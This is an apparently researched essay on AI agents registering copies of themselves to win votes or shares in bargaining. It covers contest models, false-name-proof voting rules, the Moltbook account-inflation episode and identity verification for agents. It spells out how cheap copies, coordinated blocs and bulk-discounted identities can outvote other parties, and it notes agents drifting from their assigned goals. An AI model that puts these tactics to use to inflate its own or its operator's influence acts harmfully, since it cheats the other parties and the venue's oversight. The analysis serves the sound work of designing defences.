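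Dividing money by majority vote is unstable even without copies. When A had one head, it could have offered B and C $50 each and kept $20, but D could have made one of them a better offer. An excluded party can always outbid the current agreement. Baron and Ferejohn point out that the standard theory of voting has no equilibrium in such cases unless it specifies who may make proposals and in what order. Copying might therefore seem only to give A another way to upset an agreement that was never secure.

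Copying costs A less than outbidding, and the others can respond to it differently. With one head, A had to give two parties more than $40 each to outbid the original agreement, which left it with less than $40. With three heads, it needs only one partner and can keep almost $80. Copying also lets A break the agreement without offering anyone anything.

B, C and D could protect themselves against outbidding by signing a binding contract to vote together. The contract would improve their position, but it would not save their agreement from A's copies, which can outvote the three of them without anyone breaking the contract. A and the B-C-D bloc would have three votes each and E would have one, so any two of the three could form a majority. Each would have an index of 1/3, whereas A would have 3/5 if B, C and D voted separately. E would gain the most, because its single vote would be as powerful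 as A's three, and A and the bloc would both have to bid for it.

A simpler protection is to close the list of heads before negotiations begin. Copying breaks the agreement only if A can register new heads between the deal and the vote, or reopen a settlement that has already passed. Fixing the threshold at three votes would also let the agreement pass after A copied itself, but A's three heads could then pass a rival proposal by themselves.

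A fourth head lets A end the instability. No proposal can then pass without A's votes, so a settlement that gives A the whole $120 will last, because no other proposal can offer A more. If a venue's operators judged its rules by how long settlements lasted, they might regard this as an improvement, even though the other parties get nothing.

### When copies stop voting together

Human voters usually need an agreement to form a bloc, and keeping to it can go against their interests. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers nine voters who are each equally likely to vote either way. If they all vote separately, each has a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote. If three of them agree to all vote for whatever most of them prefer, that chance rises to 39% for each member and falls to 16% for everyone else. But a member outvoted within the bloc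 has to vote against their own preference. The outsiders also have a reason to form their own blocs or lure members away, and Gelman conjectures that no arrangement of blocs would last.

Copies that all want A to receive as much as possible have no such disagreements. Gelman finds that voters who already agree gain no individual voting power from forming a bloc, but A only needs its copies to vote in its favor, whether or not each copy has such power.

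The bloc can still break up if a copy's aims change. Suppose one of A's two copies starts to bargain for itself. There are then six parties with seven votes between them, and A has two of those votes. Its index falls from 3/5 to 1/3, which is less than the 2/5 it would have had without that copy. If both copies leave, A has one vote of seven and is worse off than when it started with one of five.

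Copying can still be a good bet for A. Under the random-proposer model, A expects one-seventh of the prize for each head that remains loyal, including its original. If each of its two copies stays loyal with probability *r*, A's expected share is (1 + 2r)/7. This is more than the original 1/5 whenever r is above 20%, so A gains from copying unless the copies are very unreliable, ignoring what the extra heads cost. The calculation assumes that everyone knows which copies are loyal when the bargaining starts. A copy that defects unexpectedly, after A has turned down other partners, could do more damage. B, C and D would also need only one defector to save their agreement.

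#### Evidence from language models

Agents running on the same model can still vote against each other. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play all three representatives in a series of games, with instructions to get the best payoff for their own groups. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 possible changes under majority rule. In each of the 15, two instances combined against the third and made its group worse off. In later games under unanimity, with a different model, the representative of the group that stood to lose voted against all 83 harmful offers. The instances behaved as three parties because they had three sets of instructions. A rule that counted instances of the same model as one head would have deprived two of the groups of their votes.

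Agents that are not copies of one another can still make the same mistakes when they vote on facts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one statement bears on another, and found that their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent votes. Several firms' agents voting on whether a supplier had met its contract might therefore vote somewhat like a bloc, even without copying or common instructions. Copies of one model do not always give the same answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model.

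If A's copies had to guess how to vote, their similarity would help, but might not be enough. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairing different models or assigning different personas made agents less likely to choose the same action. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes two instances of one model that had different roles and had to settle on a meaning for a signal without agreeing on it beforehand. They often failed to choose the same meaning, even though each treated its own choice as the only natural one. A can avoid this problem by telling its copies how to vote.

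Agents may follow their instructions less closely over longer periods. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models as traders in a simulated stock market. Most kept to their assigned goal under direct pressure, but they often abandoned it when asked to continue from a record of a weaker agent drifting from its goal. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that consistently resisted this. A copy that takes over another agent's unfinished work could drift in the same way, but one started just before a vote would have little chance to.

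It is also unclear whether copies would stay in a coalition out of attachment to each other. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a game where each chose how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling a model that it was playing with itself increased cooperation in some cases and reduced it in others. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where agents proposed rules and voted on them, the agents changed their votes in 58% of rounds on average, and groups whose agents all ran on one model were more prone to tit-for-tat voting than mixed groups. The agents in these experiments had no common principal, so the results are only weak evidence about A's copies.

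If A controls the login through which a copy votes, it can also keep its bloc together by shutting down a copy that has drifted and replacing it with a fresh one that has the original instructions and no memory of the talks. Divergence therefore limits bloc voting more where the venue ties each head to a particular running agent and lets that agent keep its vote against its maker's wishes. Such a rule would protect copies that have developed their own interests, but A would still have the votes of copies that remain loyal.

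## What happens when every party makes copies

A party that copies while the others have one head each can gain a great deal, but the others can copy too. Suppose that four parties divide $1,000 in proportion to their heads, and that each head costs $1 to register and run. With one head each, every party gets $250 and keeps $249. If only one party adds a second head, it gets $400 and keeps $398. It would do best with 52 heads, which would leave it with $893.

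If the other three respond with 52 heads each, the first party's best choice rises to 239. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of networks where agents pay each other in an artificial currency, similarly found that the incentive to use false identities grows as they spread, though modest costs may deter them while few agents use them. In the $1,000 example, a modest cost would not deter even the first copier.

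### The copying contest

The economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard model of this kind of competition. Each contestant spends money that it can't recover and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys applications to lobbying, lawsuits and political advertising.

To apply the model to copying, let the prize be 1, the number of parties N and the cost of each head c. If a party has h of the H heads, it keeps

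h/H − ch

One more head raises its share by about (H − h)/H², and the party stops adding heads when this gain equals c. If all N parties do the same, H is Nh, and solving for h gives

h = (N − 1)/(N²c)

Corchón proves that the equilibrium is unique when the contestants are identical. In it, each party's share is 1/N, the same as before anyone copied. Together the parties spend (N − 1)/N of the prize on heads, which leaves each with 1/N² of the prize.

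In the example, c is 0.001 of the prize, so each party registers 187.5 heads, or about 188. The four parties spend $750 in total, and each keeps $62.50 of its $250 share. No party can do better by cutting back alone, although all four would be better off if each had one head.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse the same contest with whole numbers of identities and prove that it has an equilibrium in which each party chooses at random between the two whole numbers on either side of the formula's answer (187 and 188 here). With N parties, the group then keeps roughly 1/N of the prize in total, so larger groups lose more of it. Ten parties would spend 90% of the prize and keep 1% each.

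A valuable prize may also attract more parties. Corchón considers contestants who could do productive work instead, and who join until the contest pays no more than that work. If each could earn $10 elsewhere, ten would compete for the $1,000 and together spend $900 on heads.

The model applies to any rule that divides a prize equally among heads, and to the Nash bargaining solution, which gives each party a share of the gains from agreement proportional to its number of heads. The two firms that could gain $60 by cooperating would still divide the $60 equally, but each would spend $15 on copies, so together they would spend half of the gain.

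There is some evidence that people exploit such rules on a large scale. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) reports widespread use of false identities in cryptocurrency "airdrops" (giveaways of tokens to a project's early users) where the rewards were not proportional to what each user had put in. This supports the prediction that parties will copy, but not the more specific prediction about how much they will spend.

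### Cheaper copies do not reduce the waste

Total spending does not depend on the cost of a head. If that cost falls from $1 to 10 cents, each party registers 1,875 heads instead of about 188 and still spends $187.50. When everyone pays the same price, a party's share of the heads equals its share of the money spent on them, so the parties are competing in dollars and a lower price only changes how many heads each dollar buys. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest, a larger prize doesn't change the proportion of it that the parties spend either.

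If additional identities are completely free, there is no equilibrium. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that a party can then always increase its share by adding another.

Dividing the prize by spending instead of by heads would remove the reason to use several names, but it would not remove the waste. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) shows that a Tullock contest, which divides the prize this way, is Sybil-proof because a party can earn as much with one bid as with several. The four parties could use one name each and still spend $750.

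### Moving in turn and delegating to copies

These results assume that all the parties choose their number of heads at the same time. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies contests in which later contestants can see earlier choices. With two identical parties, choosing in turn makes no difference. Three parties together spend two-thirds of the prize if they choose simultaneously, but about 79% if they choose in turn. Five parties choosing in turn spend more in total than twenty-four choosing simultaneously.

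Parties that move early spend more to discourage those that come later. Hinnosaar's formulas give the first of three parties about 46% of the prize, the second 33% and the last 21%. But even the first party keeps less after costs than it would if all three chose at once. A venue that wanted to limit copying should therefore hide the head count until registration closes, at least if each party registers only once, as the model assumes.

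The results also assume that the cost of a party's heads is proportional to their number. If it rises with the square of the number, so that twice as many heads cost four times as much, Corchón's formula implies that the four parties spend 37.5% of the prize instead of 75%. To charge such prices, a venue would need to know which heads belong to the same party. Voting rules that charge per vote have the same problem. Bulk discounts increase spending. A result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that the four would spend the entire prize if doubling a party's heads raised its bill by only 68%.

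Finally, all of a party's heads follow one plan in the model, but a party may do better by letting some copies act independently. Suppose one of the four parties splits into two agents, each of which makes further copies to maximise its own winnings. The five competitors then register 160 heads each. The party's two agents together collect $400 and spend $320, so they keep $80 instead of $62.50, while each of the other parties keeps $40.

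The two agents compete harder than a single owner would because neither cares that its new heads reduce the other's share. Their rivals respond by registering fewer heads. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that this kind of commitment can be profitable even in games where a party gains nothing from extra identities it controls itself. But the rivals must believe that the agents are independent, and the advantage disappears if everyone copies the tactic. If all four parties did so, there would be eight independent agents, and each party would keep only about $31.

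### When some parties can copy more cheaply

Equal shares depend on equal costs. If A pays c_A for each head and B pays c_B, they spend the same amount in equilibrium, so A's share of the heads and of the prize is

c_B/(c_A + c_B)

If each head costs A $1 and B $3, each party spends $187.50. A gets $750 and keeps $562.50 after costs, while B gets $250 and keeps $62.50. With no copying and an equal split, each would get $500, so A gains from copying and has a reason to oppose limits on it. A condition in Corchón, restated in terms of costs, implies that A gains whenever B's heads cost more than about 2.4 times as much as A's.

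With more parties, those with lower costs can shut others out altogether. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, use the same model to study mining, in which computers compete to add records to the Bitcoin ledger and earn rewards roughly in proportion to their computing power. They prove that if one active miner's costs are 20% lower than another's, the cheaper miner has at least 20% of the total computing power. They also show that a miner stays out if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals' costs fall below its own add up to 100 or more.

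In the four-party example, if A pays $1 per head and everyone else pays $2, A gets 57% of the prize and the others get 14% each. If B also pays only $1, C and D face two rivals who pay half as much as they do, so they drop out and A and B divide the whole prize. Even if C and D could each keep one head for free, they would get almost nothing.

If each head counted must be a working agent, a headcount rule therefore favours the parties with the cheapest computing power, regardless of their stake in the outcome. Bitcoin mining shows how concentrated such a contest can become. Arnosti and Weinberg cite an estimate that eleven large organisations controlled more than half of mining power. They attribute this to both economies of scale and differences in electricity costs, so the estimate doesn't show the effect of cost differences alone.

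### When the largest bloc takes everything

Some rules, such as majority rule between two parties, give the whole prize to the side with the most heads. Under these rules, no fixed number of heads is an equilibrium. A party can beat a rival's 100 heads with 101, but once the heads cost nearly as much as the prize is worth, the loser would rather register none. The winner then has far more heads than it needs.

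When the party that spends the most takes the whole prize, two identical parties can reach an equilibrium only by choosing at random how much to spend. If the prize is $1,000, each is equally likely to spend any amount up to $1,000. They spend $500 each on average, or $1,000 together, and in half of all contests their combined spending exceeds the prize. If the prize were divided in proportion to spending, they would spend only $500 in total. *From Monopoly to Competition* shows more generally that any number of identical contestants gain nothing on average, after what they spend, when the largest effort takes the whole prize.

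Larger groups that decide by majority can't rely on the proportional equilibrium either. When the four parties have about 188 heads each, any three of them have about 563. The fourth could register 564 heads, outvote the other three and take the $1,000. It would then be left with $436 instead of $62.50.

### Fees and caps

A venue could try to discourage copying by charging a fee for each head. The table adds several fees and a cap to the example of four parties, $1,000 and heads that cost $1 each. These figures are calculated from the model, not taken from a published study. A *burned* fee is one that the venue destroys instead of paying to anyone.

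| Rule | Heads per party | Total lost | Each party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or cap | 187.5 | $750 | $62.50 |
| $9 fee, burned | 18.75 | $750 | $62.50 |
| $9 fee, refunded equally per head | 187.5 | $750 | $62.50 |
| $9 fee, refunded equally per party | 24.2 | $97 | $226 |
| Cap of 10 heads per party | 10 | $40 | $240 |

The burned fee raises the price of a head from $1 to $10, so each party registers a tenth as many. This may help a venue whose systems are overloaded, but the parties lose as much as they did before the fee. If the venue keeps the fee instead of burning it, the money isn't wasted, but the venue profits from copying and has less reason to stop it.

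A high enough fee per head would keep each party to one head. When the four parties have one each, adding a second would raise a party's share from 25% to 40%, so the fee would have to be at least $150 to deter it. But a venue that can't tell a party's first head from its second has to charge for both, so the four would pay $600 to be counted once each. In larger groups, the fee needed to deter copying is lower, but more parties have to pay it. With 99 parties, a fee of about 1% of the prize is enough, and together they pay 98% of the prize.

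Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, found a similar effect in markets where participants trade bundles of goods. As the market grows, each identity has less influence on prices, so a lower cost per identity is enough to make false identities unprofitable.

Refunds help only if the venue pays them by party. An equal refund per head returns the $9 that each head paid, so the fee has no effect. An equal refund per party returns only a quarter of each additional fee to the party that paid it, and the other three parties get the rest. Copying is then expensive for the individual party, but most of the money stays within the group.

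A cap on each party's heads also keeps losses low if it is below the number the parties would otherwise choose, and it can restore equal shares between parties with different costs. If A's heads cost $1 and B's cost $3, both will register 10 under a cap of 10, and each will get half the prize. But the venue has to know which heads belong to the same party, or a party can get around the limit by registering under another name. With a cap on the total number of heads, the venue wouldn't need to know this, but the cap would reward whichever party registered fastest.

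Charging each party an entry fee raises the same problem. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) cites an earlier result that higher entry costs lead to fewer contestants, but a venue that can't tell which heads belong to the same party can't charge each party just once.

#### Shrinking the prize

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose a rule that works without identifying anyone. If n heads register, the venue pays out n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the prize, divided equally among them, so each additional head halves the payment to every head. A party that registers twice gets two payments of half the size, for the same total, and registering a third head lowers its total. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no other rule of this type can pay out more without making false identities profitable.

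For four parties with one head each, the rule pays out half the prize, or $125 each, which is twice what they would keep after a copying contest. With ten parties, it pays out only about 2% of the prize, whereas a copying contest would leave them 10%. If the small cost of the first head is ignored, the shrinking prize is better for groups of up to six parties and worse for larger groups. The venue must also be able to commit to withholding the rest of the prize, since the parties will want to divide it once registration has closed.

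## Voting rules that give no reward for extra identities

A venue can discourage copying without identifying anyone by withholding more of a shared prize as more identities register. A group voting on which option to adopt has no prize to withhold, so it has to reduce the influence that votes have on the result. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) showed how much influence votes have to lose.

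Conitzer studied rules that start from a collection of votes, each ranking all the options, and that may use chance to pick a winner. The rules take no account of who cast which vote. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all the options alike. It satisfies *participation* if no voter ever does better by staying away. False-name-proofness here also covers extra votes that differ from the voter's first one. Conitzer proved that the neutral rules with both of these properties are exactly the ones that work as follows:

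1. With some fixed probability, which can be zero, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every vote ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the votes disagree, a fair coin decides between the two.

Votes have the most influence when the probability in the first step is zero. With two options, the rule then picks an option if it has every vote and otherwise tosses a coin. As Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, even a result of 100 votes to 1 would be decided by a coin toss. With more options, even a unanimous first choice may lose. If there are ten options and everyone ranks the same one first, it wins only a fifth of the time, because the draw usually leaves it out.

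### Why the number of votes cannot matter

Majority rule rewards extra identities because an extra vote can change the winner. Suppose three parties vote for option X and two for option Y. If one of the Y voters registers two extra identities, Y wins by four votes to three.

Any other neutral rule that responds to the number of votes has the same weakness. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give a short proof of the main step. Suppose someone adds a vote identical to one already cast. The original voter can't prefer the new result, or it would have had a reason to cast the second vote itself. A new voter with the same preferences can't prefer the old result, or it would have had a reason to stay away. The extra vote must therefore leave the result unchanged.

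Their proof covers rules that do not use chance, but with two options the same reasoning applies to each option's probability of winning. If X has 100 votes and Y has one, and X's votes are removed one at a time, X's probability of winning must stay the same at every step down to 1 to 1. A neutral rule has to give both options an equal chance at 1 to 1, so it has to do the same at 100 to 1.

A second vote for X could come from a copy or from another party that also wants X. A venue that can't tell which has to ignore it in either case. To avoid this, the venue could verify some of the voters' identities, which Conitzer proposed in the same year, or rely on the cost of registering to deter copies.

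### When each extra vote has a cost

Wagman and Conitzer consider a vote between two options, in which each voter gets a benefit of 1 if their preferred option wins and 0 otherwise. The first vote is free and each additional vote costs *c*, so *c* is the cost of an extra vote divided by the value of winning. If winning is worth $100 to a party and an extra identity costs $15, *c* is 0.15.

Under these assumptions a rule can respond to the number of votes, as long as one more vote never raises an option's chance of winning by more than *c*. At a tie, each option has a probability of 1/2. A lead of one vote can add at most *c* to that, a lead of two can add at most 2*c*, and so on. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the most responsive rule goes up to this limit every time. If both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability

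min(1, 1/2 + c × lead)

If only one option has votes, it wins for certain.

When *c* is 0.15 and one option leads by three votes, five to two, it wins with probability 0.95. One of its supporters could make the result certain by adding a vote, but that would cost 0.15 for a gain of 0.05. A supporter of the other option could cut the lead to two by adding a vote, raising that option's chance from 0.05 to 0.20. The gain equals the cost of the vote, so this supporter has no reason to add one.

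This rule works well in large electorates because very close results are rare. It leaves the result to chance only if the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), which is five votes when *c* is 0.1. Even if every voter is equally likely to prefer either option, the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of voters, from about 10 votes among 101 voters to about 22 among 501. With *c* at 0.1, the formula implies that the option with fewer supporters wins about 24% of the time among 11 such voters, 9% among 101 and 4% among 501. Wagman and Conitzer prove that this probability approaches zero as the electorate grows.

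The assumption that the first vote is free matters because people who have to pay for it may not vote. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, suggest compensating voters with a coupon that is useless to anyone who already has one.

### Groups that share the cost

The rule protects against a single voter who pays for its own extra votes, but not against several voters who want the same result and share the cost. Suppose each extra vote costs *c* = 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If both supporters of X add a vote, X leads by four to two and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15.

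To prevent this, a rule has to give less influence to votes for options that have more supporters. If two voters can share the cost of a third vote, that vote can add at most c/2 to their option's chance. The fourth can then add at most c/3 and the fifth at most c/4. With five votes to two, the leading option's probability of winning is

1/2 + 0.15 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.66

instead of 0.95. Wagman and Conitzer prove that this is the most responsive neutral rule under which voters never gain by jointly paying for extra votes, provided that it also satisfies participation.

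A larger electorate no longer solves the problem. In large electorates, the leading option's advantage depends almost entirely on the ratio of the votes, not on the size of the lead, and is roughly *c* times the natural logarithm of that ratio. With *c* at 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins about 57% of the time, whether the result is 2,000 to 1,000 or two million to one million. An option would need about 148 times as many votes as its rival to be certain of winning.

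Wagman and Conitzer prove that if *c* is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of voters prefer each option, the rule picks the wrong one at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows very large. If voters are evenly divided, the figure is 50%. Wagman's *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (2009) gives the full proof, which shows that the majority's option needs at least twice as many votes as the other to win more than 60% of the time at this value of *c*.

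This result assumes that the voters can commit to sharing the cost. People might find that difficult, because each supporter of X would rather let the others pay. Software agents may find it easier, since a program could collect a contribution from each and register the extra identities only if everyone had paid.

The table compares the two rules, using figures calculated from their formulas.

| Votes | Cost of an extra vote (c) | Leader's chance, rule for single voters | Leader's chance, rule for groups |
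|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2 | 0.15 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 to 2 | 0.001 | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.001 | 59.9% | 50.5% |
| 600 to 400 | 0.15 | 100% | 56% |
| 600 to 400 | 0.001 | 70% | 50.0% |

### Cheap copies and bulk discounts

The low-cost rows are probably more relevant to AI agents. If a vote is worth $1,000 to a party and another head costs $1, *c* is 0.001 and an option needs a lead of 500 votes to be sure of winning. A group of ten can't produce that lead unless someone registers hundreds of extra heads, which the rule is meant to prevent. If 60% of voters prefer one option, there must be about 2,500 voters for the result to be certain. If the cost falls to 10 cents, there must be 25,000. Cheaper heads therefore make the vote less useful, whereas in the copying contest they left the total waste unchanged.

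The relevant cost is also the lowest that any voter might face. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* shows that the venue needs only a lower bound on voters' costs, not each voter's cost. This makes the rule easier to use, but one party with very cheap copies weakens everyone's votes. A party with an unusually large stake has the same effect, because its costs are low compared with what it could win.

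The cost per identity may also fall as a party registers more of them. *Identity Amortization* (2026) would be one way to describe this problem.

Suppose a second identity costs 10% of what the voter stands to gain, and each further one costs half as much as the one before. When costs fall like this, the leading option's probability of winning under the best rule is 1/2, plus the total cost of holding as many identities as it has votes, minus the total cost of holding as many as its rival has. With five votes to two, this gives 1/2 + 0.1875 − 0.10, or about 59%, compared with 80% if every extra identity cost 10%. The total cost stays below 20% however many identities a voter holds, so even a result of 1,000 to 1 gives the leader less than a 70% chance. At 600 to 400, the two totals are almost equal and the leader's chance is close to 1/2, so a large electorate doesn't help here either.

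Such discounts seem likely for software. *Identity Amortization* examines when a cost meant to apply to each identity is paid only once for many, and treats it as established that people can reuse the required resources in practice. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that AI agents' capabilities can be duplicated at almost no marginal cost, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. Making later identities more expensive than earlier ones would not make the rule any more responsive, because any voter could stop after buying a second identity, and the best rule would then depend only on the price of that one.

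### Rules that favour a default

A group can avoid both coin tosses and fees if it treats some options differently from others. Suppose several firms are deciding which clauses to include in a contract, and each firm's view of a clause does not depend on which other clauses are included. Economists call such preferences *separable*. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, studied rules under which any set of clauses can be adopted and nobody gains by voting more than once or misreporting their preferences. They proved that such a rule must adopt each clause either whenever at least one voter supports it or only when all voters do.

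Under these rules, a single vote is enough either to impose a clause or to veto it, so a second identity adds nothing. The choice of default matters a great deal, because if a single vote can adopt a clause, one firm can force it on all the others.

A similar approach works for a single number, such as a price, if each voter prefers prices closer to its own ideal. Suppose three voters want $60, $80 and $90. The median is $80, but the voter who wants $90 can raise it to $90 by casting two extra votes. Fioravanti and Massó describe a solution that Todo and colleagues found in 2011. It adds fixed votes for a default price, one fewer than the number of votes cast, and takes the median of all the votes. With a default of $50, the five votes are $50, $50, $60, $80 and $90, and the median is $60. Adding more votes for $90 doesn't change it. The price moves away from the default only if everyone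 wants it to move in the same direction, and only as far as the most reluctant voter wants.

#### When the items depend on each other

Bonifacio and Fioravanti study preferences that are not separable. Their example is a hiring committee whose members might be glad to hire either of two professors but expect chaos if both join the department. Contract terms often depend on each other in a similar way. For example, a buyer may accept a higher price only with faster delivery.

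They prove that if voters can have any preferences over sets of items, no deterministic rule can meet all five of these conditions: nobody gains by repeating a vote, nobody gains by staying away, any set can win, the rule treats the items alike, and it uses only each voter's favourite set. All five can hold when preferences are separable, but allowing even one non-separable preference makes at least one of the otherwise suitable rules fail. A rule can meet any four of the conditions, so a venue could, for instance, ask voters for more than their favourite set.

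The first condition is weaker than Conitzer's because it covers only repeated votes that are identical. This makes the impossibility result stronger, but it also means that some rules that meet the condition would be easy to manipulate. One rule in the paper counts each distinct ballot once and adopts an item if more than half of the distinct ballots include it. Suppose there are three possible clauses and three voters. One voter wants only the first clause, another wants only the second, and the last wants none, so no clause is adopted. The first voter can then add two ballots, one for the first and second clauses and one for the first and third. The first clause is now on three of five distinct ballots and is the only one adopted, which is the result that voter wanted. An operator with several agents could do the same, because giving them different ballots is as easy as giving them different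 names.

### From votes to shares

Participation is a reasonable condition in bargaining too, since a party should not lose by turning up. Neutrality is less natural there, because bargaining already has a default outcome if the parties fail to agree. A yes-or-no vote that requires everyone's consent is false-name-proof, as is the rule that adopts a clause only unanimously, because a party needs only one identity to veto.

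Neutrality could also leave the outcome to chance. Suppose three parties use Conitzer's rule to choose among all 7,381 ways of dividing $120 in whole dollars. Whichever two divisions the rule draws, at least one party gets more under the first and another gets more under the second. If each party cares only about its own money, the votes always disagree and the rule picks a division at random. Each party would get $40 on average, but one of them could end up with almost everything. Costs are not an obvious remedy, since Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for three options under additional assumptions but could not extend it to four or more.

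The assumption that the options stay the same when more heads register carries over least well. If one party copies itself, a proposal to divide $120 equally among all heads gives that party more and the others less. Requiring unanimous consent removes the reward for extra votes on that proposal, but copying still brings extra shares if it passes.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show the same problem in payments for training data, where a provider can split its data between several accounts. The Shapley value pays each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Two providers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart therefore receive 1/2 each. If one of them splits its data between two accounts, both needed for the data to be worth anything, its total payment rises to 2/3, the same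 increase that a second head brings under the Nash solution. Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof.

They also examine the Banzhaf value, which averages a participant's contribution over all the groups it could join, with every group equally likely. In the same example, the payment per account falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after the split. The provider with two accounts still gets 1/2 in total, but the other provider's payment is halved and a quarter of the value goes unpaid. When every participant is needed, the Banzhaf value gives the same payments as the shrinking prize that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose. Both methods avoid rewarding extra identities by leaving part of the value undistributed.

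A venue may be able to do better if it knows roughly how many parties to expect. Strict false-name-proofness has to hold whatever the other parties do. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that if the participants share some knowledge of their number, other rules can waste less of the reward when everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. For example, if everyone knows there are four parties, the venue could pay out the whole prize when four heads register and nothing when there are more. No party would then want to add a fifth head if it expected the other three to register once each. But if even one party added a head, whether by mistake or because it was willing to lose its own share to hurt the others, nobody would receive anything.

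## Verifying who stands behind an agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and let agents vote on each other's posts. About 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million agents, and *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the security company Wiz of what it found in the site's database, put the average at 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, and it could not tell an AI agent from a person running a script. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, posted that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. A few days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) put his figure at one million, when the site's total was about 1.6 million. If that total included his accounts, he could have outvoted everyone else.

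An unchecked count therefore cannot show how many parties are present. The number of owners is also inexact, because it comes from records of e-mail addresses and social media handles, and one person can have several of each. A high ratio of agents to owners does not prove abuse. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in businesses, including ordinary software accounts, that found 144 for every human one.

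Nobody on Moltbook was bargaining. An account could win attention and votes for its posts, but not a share of any money, and Nagli was testing the site. The episode shows how easily someone can inflate a count, but not how many parties would do so to gain from a settlement, or how the others would respond. The false identities in cryptocurrency giveaways are better evidence on those questions.

Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A Meta executive quoted by The Decoder described it as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". The researchers could count owners only because the database linked agents to their owners. A bargaining forum with similar links could count each owner once, but it would first have to decide whether to count owners at all, and then check the owners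 as well.

### What counts as one agent

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity for software. The first belongs to the trained model, so two deployments of the same weights share it. The second belongs to a particular configuration, with its own instructions, tools and passwords. The third belongs to a single running process, and thousands of processes can share one configuration. The fourth is permission to act for a person or organisation. A forum could count any of these, or count the operators that run the software.

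The choice of what to count as a head can matter more than anything the parties do in the negotiation. Suppose firm A and an unrelated firm B must divide $120 equally by head. Both rent their agents from the same operator, which runs them all on the same model. A has twelve instances running under four credentials (digital proofs of identity, such as login keys), and they act for A and its two subsidiaries. B has one instance and one credential.

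| What counts as one head | A's heads | B's heads | A's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | 12 | 1 | $111 |
| Credential | 4 | 1 | $96 |
| Legal entity | 3 | 1 | $90 |
| Ultimate owner | 1 | 1 | $60 |
| Operator | one head for both | one head for both | no way to divide |
| Set of model weights | one head for both | one head for both | no way to divide |

Counting operators or models would treat two firms with conflicting interests as one party if they shared an operator or model. A count of models is also easy to inflate. Some identity schemes recognise a model by a hash, a short code computed from its weights, and even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. An operator could therefore make one model count as ten by slightly altering the weights of each copy.

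Counting credentials can overstate or understate the number of participants. *Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases, identifies each agent by its login key, so an operator with ten keys counts as ten agents. But Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys. Two departments with opposing interests that share a key could appear as one participant.

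When dividing money, it seems most sensible to count legal principals or their ultimate owners, because they are the ones who gain or lose. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal reason for tying agents to people or organisations: AI systems have no legal status of their own, and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal. Counting principals leaves out a copy that has developed its own interests. A panel that pools opinions about a fact has more reason to count models, since copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

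### How verification works

If a forum decides to count principals, verification takes four steps:

1. An *issuer* checks the principal. For a person, this might involve an identity document or a face scan. For a company, it might involve an entry in an official register.
2. The issuer gives the principal a credential, which in this case is a digitally signed statement that others can check for themselves.
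3. The principal binds an agent to the credential by signing a statement that the agent may act for it.
4. When the agent asks to join, the forum checks both signatures, makes sure that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential, and turns the agent away if its principal already has a head.

Lin and colleagues built a system that covers most of this. An approved institution verifies a user, who then creates a record on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and adds a linked record for each agent. Each agent's identifier is computed from its program code. When an agent deals with a stranger, it must prove both that it is running the registered program and that its user has authorised what it is doing.

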